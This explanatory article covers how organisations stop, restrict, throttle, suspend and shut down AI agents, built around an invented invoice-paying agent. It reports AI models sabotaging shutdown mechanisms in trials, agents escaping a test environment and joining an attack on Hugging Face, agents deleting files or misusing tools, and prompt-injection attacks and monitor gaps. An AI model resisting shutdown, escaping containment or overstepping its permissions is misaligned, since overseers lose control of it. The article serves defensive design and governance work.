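# Shutting down, suspending and reactivating AI agents in organisations

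## What it means to stop an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI model together with the software that lets it carry out multi-step tasks with limited human supervision. Companies and public bodies use agents to pay invoices, change records and write code. The organisation running an agent, called the deployer, sometimes needs to halt it. The agent may have made serious errors, an attacker may have taken control of it, or the provider (the company that supplies the model or the AI system) may withdraw it at short notice. The deployer can also remove some of the agent's permissions or slow it down without halting it. Afterwards, someone has to decide whether and how to return the agent to normal operation.

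Public debate tends to call the means of stopping an AI agent a kill switch. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* reports that two members of the US Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its software had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The legal scholar Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, objects to the phrase because it presents stopping as one decisive act that takes a machine from running to not running. That description fits an agent badly, as an invented but ordinary example helps to show.

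A company's invoice agent handles 6,000 invoices in a 500-minute working day, or 12 a minute. It divides the work among three sub-agents, which are agents that another agent starts to do part of its task. One reads the invoices, another matches them to purchase orders, and the third releases the payments. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance by the Australian Signals Directorate and five other agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, warns about a similar agent that handles procurement and has broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. In its example, an attacker who compromises one minor tool inherits that access and can approve payments without triggering an alert.

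### The parts, and who runs them

| Part | What it does | In the invoice agent | Who usually runs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Turns text into text, including requests for action | Produces the request to pay a given supplier | The provider |
| Harness | Ordinary software around the model that carries out its requests | Passes the payment request to the payment system | The deployer, or the provider as a hosted service |
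| Tools | Services and programs that the agent can call | Email, the accounts database, the payment system | The deployer, its bank, its software suppliers |
| Credentials | Passwords, keys and tokens that open accounts and services | The token for the payment system | Whoever controls the account |
| Memory | Information that outlasts a single step or session | The list of invoices already paid | Whoever runs the harness or the storage |
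| Sub-agents | Agents that do part of the task | Reading, matching, paying | Often the same harness, sometimes another |

The word "harness" has no settled meaning. Joshi (2026), in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, uses it for everything between a person or schedule and the model provider that a multi-step agent needs to run. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses it more narrowly in *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) for the instructions and guardrails around the model. Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026), in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, also use it broadly and divide the harness into eight components, based mainly on evidence about coding agents.

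An agent's sandbox and its permission model are easy to confuse, and the difference matters when stopping the agent. The sandbox is a technical boundary around the files, networks and programs that the agent can reach. The permission model determines which actions inside that boundary need approval and which are forbidden. An invoice agent can pay the wrong supplier even if its sandbox is intact, because the payment system is inside the boundary and the permission rules allow the payment.

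The last column of the table causes much of the practical trouble. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the customer's own program carries out the action in most uses of Claude's tools, but Anthropic's servers run web searches and some code. The provider can also host the whole harness. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes such a service, in which the harness, the log of events and the workspace for running code are separate pieces. If a harness fails, a new one can fetch the log and resume from the last event. This protects against crashes, but it also means that killing the harness process does not end the task. A deployer using a service like this has to know which control ends the session and who operates it.

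### The model requests, the harness acts

However the companies divide the parts, stopping an agent is feasible because, in Anthropic's words, "the model never runs anything on its own." To pay an invoice, for example, the harness sends the model some text and a list of available tools. The model returns a structured request that names the payment tool and gives an amount and an account. The harness then calls the payment system, using the credential for it, and sends the result back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model's reply contains no further request. OpenAI documents the same sequence for its own models.

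Joshi calls the model's reply "a request, not a decision". If the harness does not carry out the request, nothing happens to the company's money. Perez concludes that because the harness is conventional software, conventional measures such as revoking a credential, closing an account or cutting a connection will halt it. The model may still produce objections to the stop or claims that the payment is urgent, but this text has no effect.

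Some experimental evidence seems to point the other way. Perez reports more than 100,000 trials by Schlatter and colleagues across thirteen models, in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task, even when explicitly instructed to allow the shutdown. Most models were more likely to resist when that instruction was moved into the system prompt, the standing text that takes priority over a user's messages. But a sabotaging command, like a payment request, takes effect only when a program executes it. The trials are therefore evidence against relying on instructions, or on any switch the agent's own tools can reach, to stop an agent, but not against using a control outside its reach. The scenarios were also artificial, and in a separate benchmark of realistic, benign tasks, the rate of resistance to shutdown was only about 16%.

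The hard part is keeping the control out of the agents' reach. In the Hugging Face case, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate and got onto the open internet, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion with its own defences, without knowing where it came from. The incident is therefore consistent with the principle that ordinary controls can halt an agent, although OpenAI's own controls did not stop these agents.

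The invoice agent's payment token, and the switch that disables it, should be somewhere that none of the three sub-agents can write to. A deployer can fit such a control at points ranging from the model connection to the bank account.

### Why "off" is ambiguous

Suppose a manager presses Stop at 11 a.m. The model stops producing output immediately. If the payment system sends its queue to the bank every 15 minutes, up to 180 approved payments may still be in the queue, and they will still be sent on schedule. A job that retries failed payments is set to run that evening. The payment sub-agent is still processing a batch of matched invoices it received two minutes before the stop.

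Lu (2026) notes in *Safe AI Evaluation* that an agent under test may already have delegated work, scheduled a future action or launched a program that runs independently before it is stopped. Its saved instructions and shared memory can go on affecting other agents after the original run has ended. Stopping the agent can also trigger a new task if another program is set to launch one when the agent's regular signal ceases. Lu writes about test environments, but these mechanisms are not specific to them.

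A manager cannot rely on the screen to show whether an agent has stopped. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) tested the stop functions of three coding agents, five runs each. In Claude Code, the stop command reported success and removed the task from the list while the underlying process kept running. Codex CLI, OpenAI's equivalent, stopped the right task. Google's Gemini CLI could list background processes but had no tool for stopping them. Some ambiguity is intentional. Anthropic's *Manage multiple agents with agent view* explains that background sessions keep running without a terminal window attached, so closing a window does not stop them. In Docker's software for running agents, cancelling a wait for background tasks leaves the tasks running, and a task marked "stopped" may still be shutting down.

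*Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) reports the most systematic measurements. Khan tested six open-source frameworks, the toolkits developers use to build harnesses, including LangGraph, CrewAI and OpenAI's Agents SDK. The tests used small workflows without a model, so that the results would reflect only the framework. In one test, Khan cancelled a run while a tool was working and checked whether the tool's action took place after the software had confirmed the cancellation. In all six frameworks, the action still took place with at least one way of running the tool. This fault affects only the action in progress, so the invoice agent would make one stray payment rather than pay the whole queue.

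Khan found a more troubling fault in approval pauses, which five of the frameworks provide so that a developer can hold an action until a person approves it. In all five, the pause held back that action but not another one issued in the same step. A clerk could be deciding whether to reject one payment while a different payment left the company. With real models driving the frameworks, this happened in 215 of 1,200 runs. However, Khan had written the tasks so that the fault could appear. On more natural customer-service tasks, the models issued their changes one at a time and the fault did not occur. The results show that the fault exists and how it works, but not how often it costs anyone money.

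"The invoice agent is off" therefore combines at least four claims, each of which can be true while the others are false: that the model is producing no requests, that no harness is carrying out requests, that the credentials no longer work, and that nothing already queued, scheduled or delegated will act later.

### Stop categories and the safe state

Engineers of industrial machinery met a version of this problem long ago, and the standard IEC 60204-1, which covers the electrical equipment of machines, separates three kinds of stop. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories*, from a maker of robot arms, gives them in plain terms:

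- Category 0 stops the machine by removing power immediately.
- Category 1 brings the machine to a controlled stop and then removes power.
- Category 2 brings the machine to a controlled stop and leaves the power on.

The categories also differ in when engineers may use them. According to *Stop Category*, by the industrial sensor manufacturer wenglor, engineers may use categories 0 and 1 in the event of danger, but category 2 only for a change of operating mode.

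The standard does not cover software agents, but its distinctions apply to them fairly well. Cancelling the invoice agent's payment token in the middle of a transaction is close to category 0. Letting the sub-agent finish and record the current payment before cancelling the token is close to category 1. Pausing the agent with its token still valid is close to category 2. Such a pause is reasonable while someone corrects a setting, but unwise if an attacker may have a copy of the token.

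The analogy between an AI agent and a robot arm is weakest when it comes to power. Someone can cut the arm's power supply, but an agent may have a dozen credentials from several companies, and cancelling them all will not necessarily recall a payment already in the bank's queue.

The condition a stop leads to matters more than the kind of stop. An agent is in a safe state when it has halted and nothing it left behind can cause further harm. Perez's example of a halt without a safe state is the Lac-Mégantic disaster. On 5 July 2013 an engineer parked a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope above the Quebec town. He applied too few hand brakes to hold it, so the train also depended on air brakes, which needed a running locomotive. That locomotive caught fire during the night, and firefighters shut off its fuel and switched off its electrical breakers, as railway instructions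 directed. With the locomotive off, the air pressure leaked away, the train rolled into the town, and 47 people died.

The train had been standing still for hours when the shutdown of a component released it. Nobody present had recognised that this component was holding the train in place. The same can happen on a smaller scale in software. If the matching sub-agent is also the only check against duplicate invoices, switching it off before the payment sub-agent is more dangerous than leaving both running.

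### Escalator or chemical plant

Perez compares two older machines. An escalator is generally safe to stop at once. The danger is visible, anyone may press the button, and the machine does nothing further once it halts. An abrupt stop can still throw riders off balance, and some escalators slow down gradually for ordinary stops.

A chemical plant is different because the running process keeps heat, pressure and reactive material in check. Cutting the power at the wrong moment can cause the explosion or toxic release that the operator wanted to prevent. Trained staff therefore follow written procedures to shut the plant down in a set order, and automatic systems bring it to a defined safe state when a measurement crosses a threshold.

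Like the plant, the invoice agent has to be stopped in a particular order. Its reading sub-agent alone could be stopped like the escalator, because if it is cut off mid-invoice, the worst result is that someone has to read the invoice again. But if the payment sub-agent loses its connection after the bank has accepted a payment and before the accounts database has recorded it, the invoice looks unpaid, and the agent may pay it again on restarting. Khan reproduced a related fault in both versions of LangGraph, where a step that had acted before a pause ran again from its beginning when the run resumed, and so acted twice. A clean stop first prevents new payments, then settles the ones in progress, then deals with the queue and the evening job, and only then removes what remains.

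The resemblance has limits. A badly timed halt would leave this company with some duplicate payments and a day of reconciling accounts. That damage is usually reversible, so the case for cutting access at once is stronger than it would be in a refinery. If an attacker is directing the payments, each minute of an orderly wind-down may release 12 more. Perez treats agents as a separate class because their activity spreads across several companies and because an agent, unlike a reactor, may resist being stopped. Both are reasons to work out the order of shutdown in advance.

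### Stopping too little and stopping too much

A stop can halt too little or too much. If the main agent halts but the payment sub-agent keeps running, the sub-agent makes 120 payments in ten minutes while everyone believes payments have stopped. A stop that is too broad halts sound work. Turning the agent off for a full day leaves 6,000 invoices unprocessed, and disabling a bank login that the agent shares with the payroll system also stops wages.

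Most of the evidence concerns failures to stop a system that should have been stopped. Perez used two language models to code 1,213 recorded incidents of AI harm and found that roughly 80% involved no stop at all. Because a collection of harms will contain few needless shutdowns, this figure doesn't show which error is more common. Needless shutdowns do occur. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone until it could restore access in stages.

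A deployer with poor records may not know everything its agent has started. It will then either miss some of that work when it stops the agent or, as Lu points out, have to interrupt unrelated work to be sure of stopping it all.

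## Restricting, throttling, suspending and shutting down

A deployer can stop an agent partly or completely. It can take away some of the agent's permissions (restriction), limit how fast or how much the agent acts (throttling), pause it (suspension), or end both its operation and its access (shutdown).

| Degree | What the deployer changes | What the agent can still do | What state survives | How to reverse it |
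|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restriction | Blocks some actions or requires approval for them | Everything else, at full speed | All of it | Restore the permission |
| Throttling | Sets a limit on pace or total | The same actions, more slowly or up to a cap | All of it | Raise the limit |
| Suspension | Stops the harness from carrying out further steps | Nothing until someone resumes it | A saved record of the task | Check the record, then resume |
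| Shutdown | Ends the processes, cancels access, blocks relaunch | Nothing | Logs and stored data, for investigation | Start again with new credentials |

The table runs only roughly from mild to severe. A strict restriction can cost a company nearly as much work as a shutdown.

### Restriction

The company restricts the invoice agent by changing the rules for its tool calls, either in the harness or in a gateway, a program that all of those calls pass through. The model can still generate a call to make a payment, but the harness or gateway blocks it. With read-only access, for instance, the agent can still read invoices, match them to purchase orders and list the ones for a clerk to pay.

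Read-only access is simple to apply but stops agents from doing much of their legitimate work. *LEANGUARD* (2026), which tests formally verified rules for agents' tool calls, includes a read-only deployment. No attacks that depended on changing data succeeded there, but the share of legitimate tasks completed fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. Controlling tool calls also does not reliably prevent harmful replies. Attacks that aimed to produce a harmful reply succeeded in 30.2% of guarded customer-service and travel episodes, compared with 41.0% without the guard. An invoice agent with read-only access could still mislead a clerk about a supplier's new bank details.

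Removing a single tool is a narrower restriction, and the evidence conflicts on how much it reduces the share of tasks an agent completes. AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, messaging and office tasks, tests agents against prompt injection, in which attackers plant instructions in the material the agent reads. One of its defences is a tool filter. Before the agent starts, a model reads the task description and picks the tools the agent will probably need, and the harness withholds the others. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) recalculated the filter's results from AgentDojo's published runs and found no reduction. With the filter, the agent completed 69.7% of legitimate tasks, compared with 67.1% without any defence, and 6.5% of attacks succeeded. In *NOMOS* (2026), the same filter reduced completed tasks from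 79.2% to 58.3%, and 11.8% of attacks succeeded. In *The Same Zero* (2026), it stopped every attack but reduced completed tasks from 86.6% to 25.0%.

The spread probably reflects differences in the models and tasks, especially in how accurate the selecting model's choices were. A manager who removes one tool after an incident has an advantage over the filter, because the incident usually shows which tool is the problem. The manager can still misjudge how many tasks depend on it.

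A finer restriction leaves the tool in place but limits its use. Brooker (2026) gives the example of a gateway rule that lets a refund agent issue only refunds below 500, whatever its prompt or memory contains. *NOMOS* turns written policies into checks on each call. In its AgentDojo comparison, these checks stopped every attack and lowered the share of tasks completed by 8.3 percentage points, less than half the drop caused by the tool filter.

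The company could also require a person to approve every payment. At 12 payments a minute, that would mean 720 decisions an hour, enough to occupy six clerks full time if each decision takes 30 seconds. Sending only suspicious payments to a person would reduce the work, if something can identify them. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) used small language models to judge tool calls and gated the ones they scored as risky. The strictest version reduced successful attacks from 45 to 4 in 949 runs, but it gated 78% of all calls. At that rate, people would still have to review about 560 of the invoice agent's payments an hour. A lighter version gated 12% of calls but clearly reduced attacks in only one of the test environments. Approval also depends on the harness holding back everything it should. In Khan's tests, all five frameworks with approval pauses failed to do this.

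### Throttling

Throttling limits how fast an agent can act, or how much it can do in total, without removing any of its permissions. According to TechTarget, a rate governor tracks an agent's spending, its calls to other services and the amount of text it sends to and from a model, and restricts the agent when any of these exceeds its limit. Throttling is mainly a defence against runaway loops, but it also gives people time to investigate a suspected fault.

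The usual method for limiting pace is the token-bucket algorithm. (The tokens here are just counters, unrelated to the token that opens the payment system.) The bucket holds a fixed maximum number of tokens and refills at a steady rate. Each payment uses up one token, and when the bucket is empty, the next payment has to wait or fail. If the bucket starts full with *B* tokens and refills at *r* a minute, the number of payments in the first *t* minutes can never exceed

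*B* + *rt*.

Suppose the company gives the invoice agent a bucket of 20 tokens that refills at 2 tokens a minute. The agent tries to make 12 payments a minute, so the bucket loses a net 10 tokens a minute and is empty after two minutes. By then 24 payments have gone out, as many as without the throttle. The agent then makes 2 payments a minute, or 116 in the remaining 58 minutes. The total for the hour is 140 payments instead of 720.

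A large bucket lets the agent handle a normal burst, such as a batch of invoices that arrives at nine o'clock, but it also lets a faulty agent run at full speed for longer. A company that throttles an agent because it suspects a fault should therefore start with an empty bucket, which lowers the first hour's maximum to 120 payments. Throttling also creates a backlog, since the original settings allow at most 1,020 of the 6,000 payments over the full 500-minute day.

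A limit on the number of payments doesn't limit the total paid out, since a single payment can be for any amount. A spending cap does, and so does combining the bucket with a restriction on payment size. If the gateway also refused any payment of 500 or more, as in Brooker's refund rule, the total would stay below 70,000 in the first hour.

All copies of the agent must share one bucket. If the agent can start five payment sub-agents and each gets its own bucket, the maximum for the hour rises from 140 to 700. *Four experiments in AI agent kill switches* (Hemingway, 2026) tests a spending ceiling among other controls and recommends keeping their state in Redis, a database that several programs can share.

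### Circuit breakers

A throttle applies the same limit whether the agent is working well or badly. A circuit breaker responds to what the agent does, and it cuts off an activity without waiting for a person. Zof AI's *kill switches and circuit breakers designing graceful stand down for reliability agents*, a vendor's article, recommends that a breaker trip on a pattern of behaviour and not on a single fault. Software engineers usually build the breaker as a machine with three states, named after an electrical circuit, in which current flows when the circuit is closed. For the invoice agent, the states and some example thresholds might be:

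- **Closed:** Payments go through. The breaker counts faults, such as rejections by the bank or duplicate invoice numbers, among the last 20 payments. Five faults open it.
- **Open:** The breaker refuses all payments. After 15 minutes it becomes half-open.
- **Half-open:** The breaker lets three payments through as a trial. If all three succeed, it closes and clears its count. If one fails, it opens for another 15 minutes.

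If every payment suddenly goes wrong, this breaker opens after about 25 seconds. The agent can keep reading and matching invoices in the meantime.

Engineers designed the half-open state for faults such as an overloaded server, which recovers when traffic stops. Waiting does not fix an agent under an attacker's control. Its three trial payments to a fraudulent account may all succeed, and the breaker will then close. If the trigger suggests an attack, the breaker should stay open until a person has investigated.

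A breaker also misses harm that looks like normal traffic. An agent that makes one faulty payment in every ten, evenly spaced, produces two faults in any 20 payments and never reaches the threshold, although it makes 72 faulty payments an hour. A threshold of two would catch this agent, but ordinary bank rejections would also trip the breaker. Lowering the threshold doesn't help if the breaker can't detect the fault. For example, when the agent pays a plausible invoice from a fraudulent supplier and the bank accepts the payment, the breaker records a success.

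Watching several signals narrows this gap. A security executive quoted by IT Brew suggests looking for sudden spikes in call rates and unusually large data transfers. Neither would reveal the fraudulent supplier, because the agent pays that invoice at its normal speed. Catching the fraud requires a check outside the agent's traffic, such as a call to the supplier.

### Suspension

Suspension stops further steps but keeps what the agent needs to continue. Its narrow form, session quarantine, holds one problematic thread or queue of transactions without crashing the agent or the systems that depend on it, according to TechTarget. The company could quarantine the batch from one suspicious supplier while the agent keeps paying the others. MuleSoft, which sells a gateway for agents, lets its customers stop a single request, a session, one running copy of an agent, or an entire tenant (a customer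 or unit with its own space on a shared platform).

The harness saves a checkpoint so that someone can resume the paused agent. The checkpoint records the exchange with the model so far, the results of its tool calls, the current step and any pending approvals. When someone resumes the agent, the harness loads the checkpoint and sends the relevant parts to the model, which has no other information about where the task stood.

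The checkpoint records the situation when the agent was paused, which may have changed by the time it resumes. Suppose the agent looks up an invoice at 11:00, finds it unpaid and prepares to pay it. The company then suspends the agent. At 12:30 a clerk pays the invoice by hand. At 14:00 the agent resumes from a checkpoint that lists the invoice as unpaid, and pays it again. The agent could also act on a purchase order that was cancelled during the pause, or send money to a supplier's old bank account.

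The harness can prevent most of this by making the agent reread the relevant records before its first action after a pause. It should also discard old approvals, because a clerk who approved a payment in the morning relied on facts that may have changed since. The payment system can also refuse any request based on an outdated version of the record. The longer the pause, the more the agent has to recheck, and after a few days a fresh start may be simpler.

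Suspension is riskier if someone has manipulated the agent. The checkpoint includes any attacker's instructions in the exchange with the model, so the attack continues when the agent resumes. For a coding agent caught up in a malware attack, TechTarget suggests replacing the agent's secrets and marking its stored context as invalid. The checkpoint can then still be used as evidence, but no longer to restart the agent.

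### Shutdown

A shutdown ends the agent's running processes, removes its access and prevents it from starting again. If the company leaves the launch schedule in place, a new copy may start the next morning and request a new token.

TechRadar's *CrowdStrike launches 'AI kill switch' it claims can stop rogue agents* describes a commercial product of this kind. When an authorised administrator triggers it, the software stops the agent from executing, a policy keeps the agent from relaunching on the chosen machine or group of machines, and the agent loses access to the company's network. At launch, the software could stop execution only at the gateway, with a version for the machines themselves to follow, so an agent that bypassed the gateway would have escaped that step.

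ServiceNow, whose platform runs business workflows and agents, separates the same tasks. It tells administrators to first cancel the execution plans still marked as in progress, and then deactivate the trigger so that the agent doesn't start again during the investigation.

An agent needs its own access rights if it is to be shut down without disturbing others. According to Help Net Security's *JetStream Security enables on-demand shutdown of compromised AI agents* (2026), JetStream's product revokes only the targeted agent's rights, and the deployer can restore them later. This method would not work for the invoice agent if it shared a bank login with payroll.

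A shutdown order may also fail to arrive. Zof AI proposes giving the agent a lease, a permission to operate that something outside the agent has to keep renewing. If a check fails or times out, the agent stops. TechTarget likewise recommends a locked or limited mode for an agent whose kill switch has lost its network connection. A network fault will then halt a healthy agent, however, so a company with an unreliable network may prefer the limited mode. Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* recommends testing shutdowns with a stand-down drill, which checks whether agents ordered to stop have lost their access and stopped acting. According to the article, the drill must test agents while they work as a team.

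A shutdown discards the agent's working state, though the company should keep the logs and stored memory for the investigation. Returning the agent to service then means starting it afresh, usually in stages.

### Graduated containment in MI9

Some designs combine several degrees into a fixed ladder. The most detailed is by Wang, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *MI9*, most of whom worked on model risk at the bank Barclays. MI9 is a layer of software that monitors agents while they run and responds to violations at one of four levels:

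1. **Monitoring:** The agent keeps working, but MI9 collects more data and asks a person to confirm high-risk decisions.
2. **Planning intervention:** The agent may finish its current task, but it cannot make new plans or change its goals until someone has reviewed it.
3. **Tool restriction:** MI9 withdraws categories of tools or replaces them with read-only versions.
4. **Execution isolation:** MI9 moves the agent to a controlled environment, where its tool calls return realistic responses but have no effect. Staff can then observe what the agent would have done.

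Termination is outside the ladder, as a reserve for critical violations that the four levels fail to contain.

The level depends on the violation and on how capable the agent is. MI9 scores an agent from 0 to 3 on twelve criteria, which cover its autonomy, its ability to adapt and how much it remembers between sessions. The total divided by 36 gives an index between 0 and 1, with four tiers separated at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. An agent in a higher tier faces a harsher response to the same violation. For a top-tier trading agent in a normal market, Wang and colleagues suggest closer monitoring when it departs from its strategy by more than two standard deviations, restriction when it trades an instrument without authorisation, and isolation when its position exceeds 150% of the limit.

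The order of the levels suits some agents better than others. If the invoice agent's current task is the whole day's batch, the second level lets it pay every remaining invoice, so tool restriction should come first for this agent. The ladder also has no separate level for throttling, although MI9's rules can limit how often an agent uses a tool.

Wang and colleagues tested MI9, without running live agents, on 1,033 invented scenarios, 362 of which contained no attack. One Gemini model wrote the scenarios and the records of what the agents did, a second produced the logs of how each monitoring system responded, and the same type of model as the first scored the results. On this test, MI9 detected 99.8% of violations and blocked 57.8% of attempts. The better of two combinations of existing tools detected 94.0% and blocked 11.6%.

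These figures are weak evidence for the ladder. Language models produced both the behaviour and the monitoring logs, so the results only show how well the design works in simulation. The test measured detection and blocking but not how much useful work the agents completed, so it can't show whether four levels preserve more work than a plain shutdown would, which is the main argument for having them.

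### Gradual measures or a kill switch

Wang and colleagues keep termination in reserve because ending a trading agent mid-task can leave a bank with unhedged positions. Cerbos, which sells access-control software, extends the argument to hospitals and payment networks in *It's a dimmer switch, not a kill switch*. If an agent does a job that a person used to do, stopping it instantly creates a new incident. Cerbos therefore favours gradually reducing the agent's access while staff fix the problem.

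Straiker, which sells a kill switch, objects that blocking a dangerous tool call leaves the agent vulnerable, because the attacker's instruction may still be in its memory and the next call may get past the rule. An opinion article in TechInformed argues that a company that needs a kill switch has given its agent too many privileges. Tight privileges do reduce how often a company has to intervene, but an invoice agent must be able to pay invoices, and that privilege is enough to pay the wrong supplier.

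The dispute depends largely on whether the deployer can still trust the agent's instructions and memory. If the agent misreads one supplier's invoices, a narrow restriction removes the danger and lets the rest of the work continue. If an attacker may be directing the agent, the attacker could use any permission left in place. The Israeli security company Check Point makes this distinction, according to the Finnish technology outlet ETN. It recommends stopping a hijacked agent immediately and automatically, because no person can react fast enough. It considers it far more common for an agent to pursue its task too single-mindedly and, when it meets an obstacle, delete files or use a tool it should not. In that case, it recommends steering the agent.

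It is difficult to tell the two cases apart in time. In Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it's now able to shut down rogue AI agents*, Ariel Parnes of the security company Mitiga objects that a brake "doesn't tell you when to press it." A deployer will often have to weigh the expected loss from each option and choose before it knows the cause.

### Steering an agent to a safe alternative

Steering compares each planned action with the original task, blocks dangerous actions and offers the agent a safe way to continue. In the Strands Agents toolkit, a steering program runs before a tool call and either lets the call proceed, returns corrective feedback so that the agent can try again, or interrupts the agent and hands control to a person. For example, if a refund agent skips a required check, the feedback can direct it to do the check first.

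ETN reports that in Check Point's own experiments, offering agents a safe alternative prevented attacks about as well as blocking alone, and the agents finished their tasks almost as often as they did without any security mechanism. ETN gives no figures for these differences. Check Point, which sells security products, ran the experiments in a research environment and did not measure the performance of a product.

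Other research supports parts of this result. In *LEANGUARD*, a judge flagged 9.7% of episodes with no guard, 5.6% when the guard only blocked calls, and 6.5% when it also gave the agent feedback. Adding feedback therefore weakened the protection only slightly, and an audit found that some of the flags were mistaken. *Environment Steering* (2026) tracked how data moved between tools and let agents try again after a refusal. It reports more completed tasks and fewer successful attacks on nearly all of its benchmarks.

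*AgentBoundary* (2026) intervened earlier, by rewriting the agent's decision before it became an action. Agents completed more legitimate tasks in all ten combinations of model and harness tested, and safety against covert attacks held steady or improved in eight. A method that only blocked tool calls did worse on difficult but legitimate tasks with all four models in the comparison. Safety fell in the other two combinations, which is a reason to keep a hard block as a backup, since a manipulated model may disregard the correction.

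Steering can also harm a run that is going well. *From Uncertainty to Action* (2026) replayed recorded runs up to a random step, inserted a guiding message and let the agent finish. In runs that would otherwise have succeeded, every steering method lowered the average score. The signals that best predicted whether a run would fail also differed from those that best located where it went wrong. A deployer would therefore do better to steer when the agent requests a forbidden action than whenever a monitor suspects the task is going badly.

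## Who decides to stop an agent, and on what evidence

Suppose a company's invoice agent has been paying a supplier's invoices into a new account since Monday, and the supplier phones to say it never changed its bank details. The clerk who takes the call now knows more about the problem than anyone else in the company but has no way to stop the agent. The security team could cancel the agent's payment token, but the team's monitors show normal traffic. The accounts manager, who is responsible for the agent's work, is in a meeting, and the agent is still making 12 payments a minute.

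Perez separates four questions that are combined in this case: what can be stopped, who has the authority to stop it, what evidence is enough, and whose knowledge counts in judging that evidence. The table compares the answers for two older machines with those for the invoice agent.

| Question | Escalator | Chemical plant | Invoice agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is it possible to stop? | The whole machine, at once | The plant, in a set order | The model, the harness, a tool or the payment token, each separately |
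| Who may stop it? | Anyone present | Qualified operators, regulators, courts | It varies by part: the accounts manager, the security team, the provider, the bank |
| What evidence is enough? | A visible accident | A reading that crosses a threshold set in advance | Whatever the company has written down, if anything |
| Whose knowledge counts? | Any bystander's | Certified experts' and officials' | Unclear: the clerk knows the payments, the security team knows the traffic |

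An organisation can settle who may stop an agent without settling what evidence justifies it, or the reverse. When the US government made Anthropic restrict two of its models in June 2026, the company accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a fair and transparent process. But it disputed the evidence, a method of bypassing the models' safeguards that it considered narrow and already known. The EU's AI Act obliges some deployers to suspend a risky system, but Perez objects that it does not specify who may give the order.

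Many companies have not decided this either. The professional association ISACA (2026) polled more than 3,400 people in IT audit, security, privacy and related work, and 56% did not know how quickly they could halt an AI system after a security incident. According to IDM's *Most AI Initiatives miss Expected ROI*, 39% did not know whether their organisation had a documented process for shutting one down. Infosecurity Magazine's *Most Cybersecurity Staff Don’t Know How Fast They Could Stop a Cyber-Attack* attributes part of the uncertainty to confusion over who is responsible for a company's AI applications. The poll did not measure how fast anyone could act, and some respondents may have had no reason to know the answers.

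### How recorded incidents ended

Perez's finding that roughly 80% of harmful AI incidents involved no stop comes from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near-harms. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex independently classified 1,400 incidents, using a summary and up to eight reports for each. They assessed whether AI was central to the harm, what stopped the system, if anything, and whether a stop had been feasible. Perez resolved their disagreements with rules registered beforehand and decided the hardest cases personally. The final set of 1,213 excludes 187 incidents in which AI was only incidental.

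The system was stopped in 241 of these incidents. Companies halted or withdrew their own systems in 76, public agencies ordered stops in 58, courts ordered them in 41, and platforms or cloud providers cut off systems in 34. Only 32 were stopped by a technical cut-off built into the system, which is what "kill switch" usually suggests. Most recorded stops therefore depended on somebody's decision. An automatic cut-off that acts early enough prevents the harm, and harms that never happened seldom reach the database, so the low count doesn't show that automatic cut-offs work badly.

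In the other 972 incidents, a stop was possible in principle. In 340 of them, somebody had the means to stop the system and did not use it. In 506, the legal authority to require a stop was missing, and in 126, the technology to carry one out was missing. For agentic systems, however, the missing element was technical in 30 of 35 cases.

Those 30 cases provide little evidence about software agents, because only 6 involved them, while 15 involved vehicles and 8 involved robots. The 506 legal gaps also matter little to a company that wants to stop its own agent, because it needs no new law to do so. The 340 unused stops are closer to its situation, but that category is one of the least certain. The two models agreed on feasibility in only 60% of incidents, and Perez counted cases that remained too close to call as unused stops. Perez also rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which the models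 had agreed, and 5 needed correcting.

### Four ways to assign the authority

A company can give the power to stop an agent to its security team, the agent's business owner, every employee, or an automatic trigger.

CrowdStrike's kill switch, as Cybernews describes it, gives the decision to the security team. Such a team knows how attackers behave, often works around the clock and has no stake in the agent's output. But in the invoice case, it would be among the last to notice a problem and would have little idea what a day without the agent costs.

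The business owner knows the suppliers and the cost of an interruption. According to Help Net Security, JetStream's product links every agent to an accountable owner and records each action with a timestamp, so a company can later show who stopped an agent and why. But the owner may be on holiday, or have a reason to hesitate if their own targets depend on the agent. Perez writes that whoever profits from the continued operation of any AI system may have no incentive to interrupt it.

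A rule that any employee can stop the agent lets the people who see harm act on it, but it also allows misuse. The British railway company Greater Anglia counted 219 malicious uses of its emergency alarms in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay. A company can control misuse by its staff more easily than a railway can control misuse by passengers, since software can require a login and record who pressed the button.

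SC Media's commentary *A ‘kill switch’ law only makes sense for a worst-case scenario* argues for an automatic trigger that ends access the instant a system's behaviour departs from policy, because the system has already acted by the time a person reaches for a switch. In the ten minutes a person may take to respond, the agent can make 120 payments. But an automatic trigger misses the same problems a circuit breaker does, and it can also go off without cause. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warns in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* that a switch for AI models could do economic harm "if it's triggered too aggressively or without clear standards." Check Point says in ETN's *Tekoälyagentin tappokytkin on vasta viimeinen keino* that users may start to work around security mechanisms that interrupt them too readily.

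These arrangements are compatible if the authority to stop an agent depends on how much the stop would interrupt. TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*, an opinion article by a data executive at the software company ThoughtSpot, argues that shutting down everything to stop one agent can cause more damage than the incident. A company should let only a few people order such a shutdown. Holding the payments to one supplier for half an hour disrupts almost nothing, so every clerk can be allowed to do it.

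When an agent comes inside purchased software, IT Brew raises the question of whether the vendor or the customer's chief information officer gets to stop it. In a case like the clerk's, the customer's staff see the harm first, so the customer needs at least one way to stop the agent without the vendor's help.

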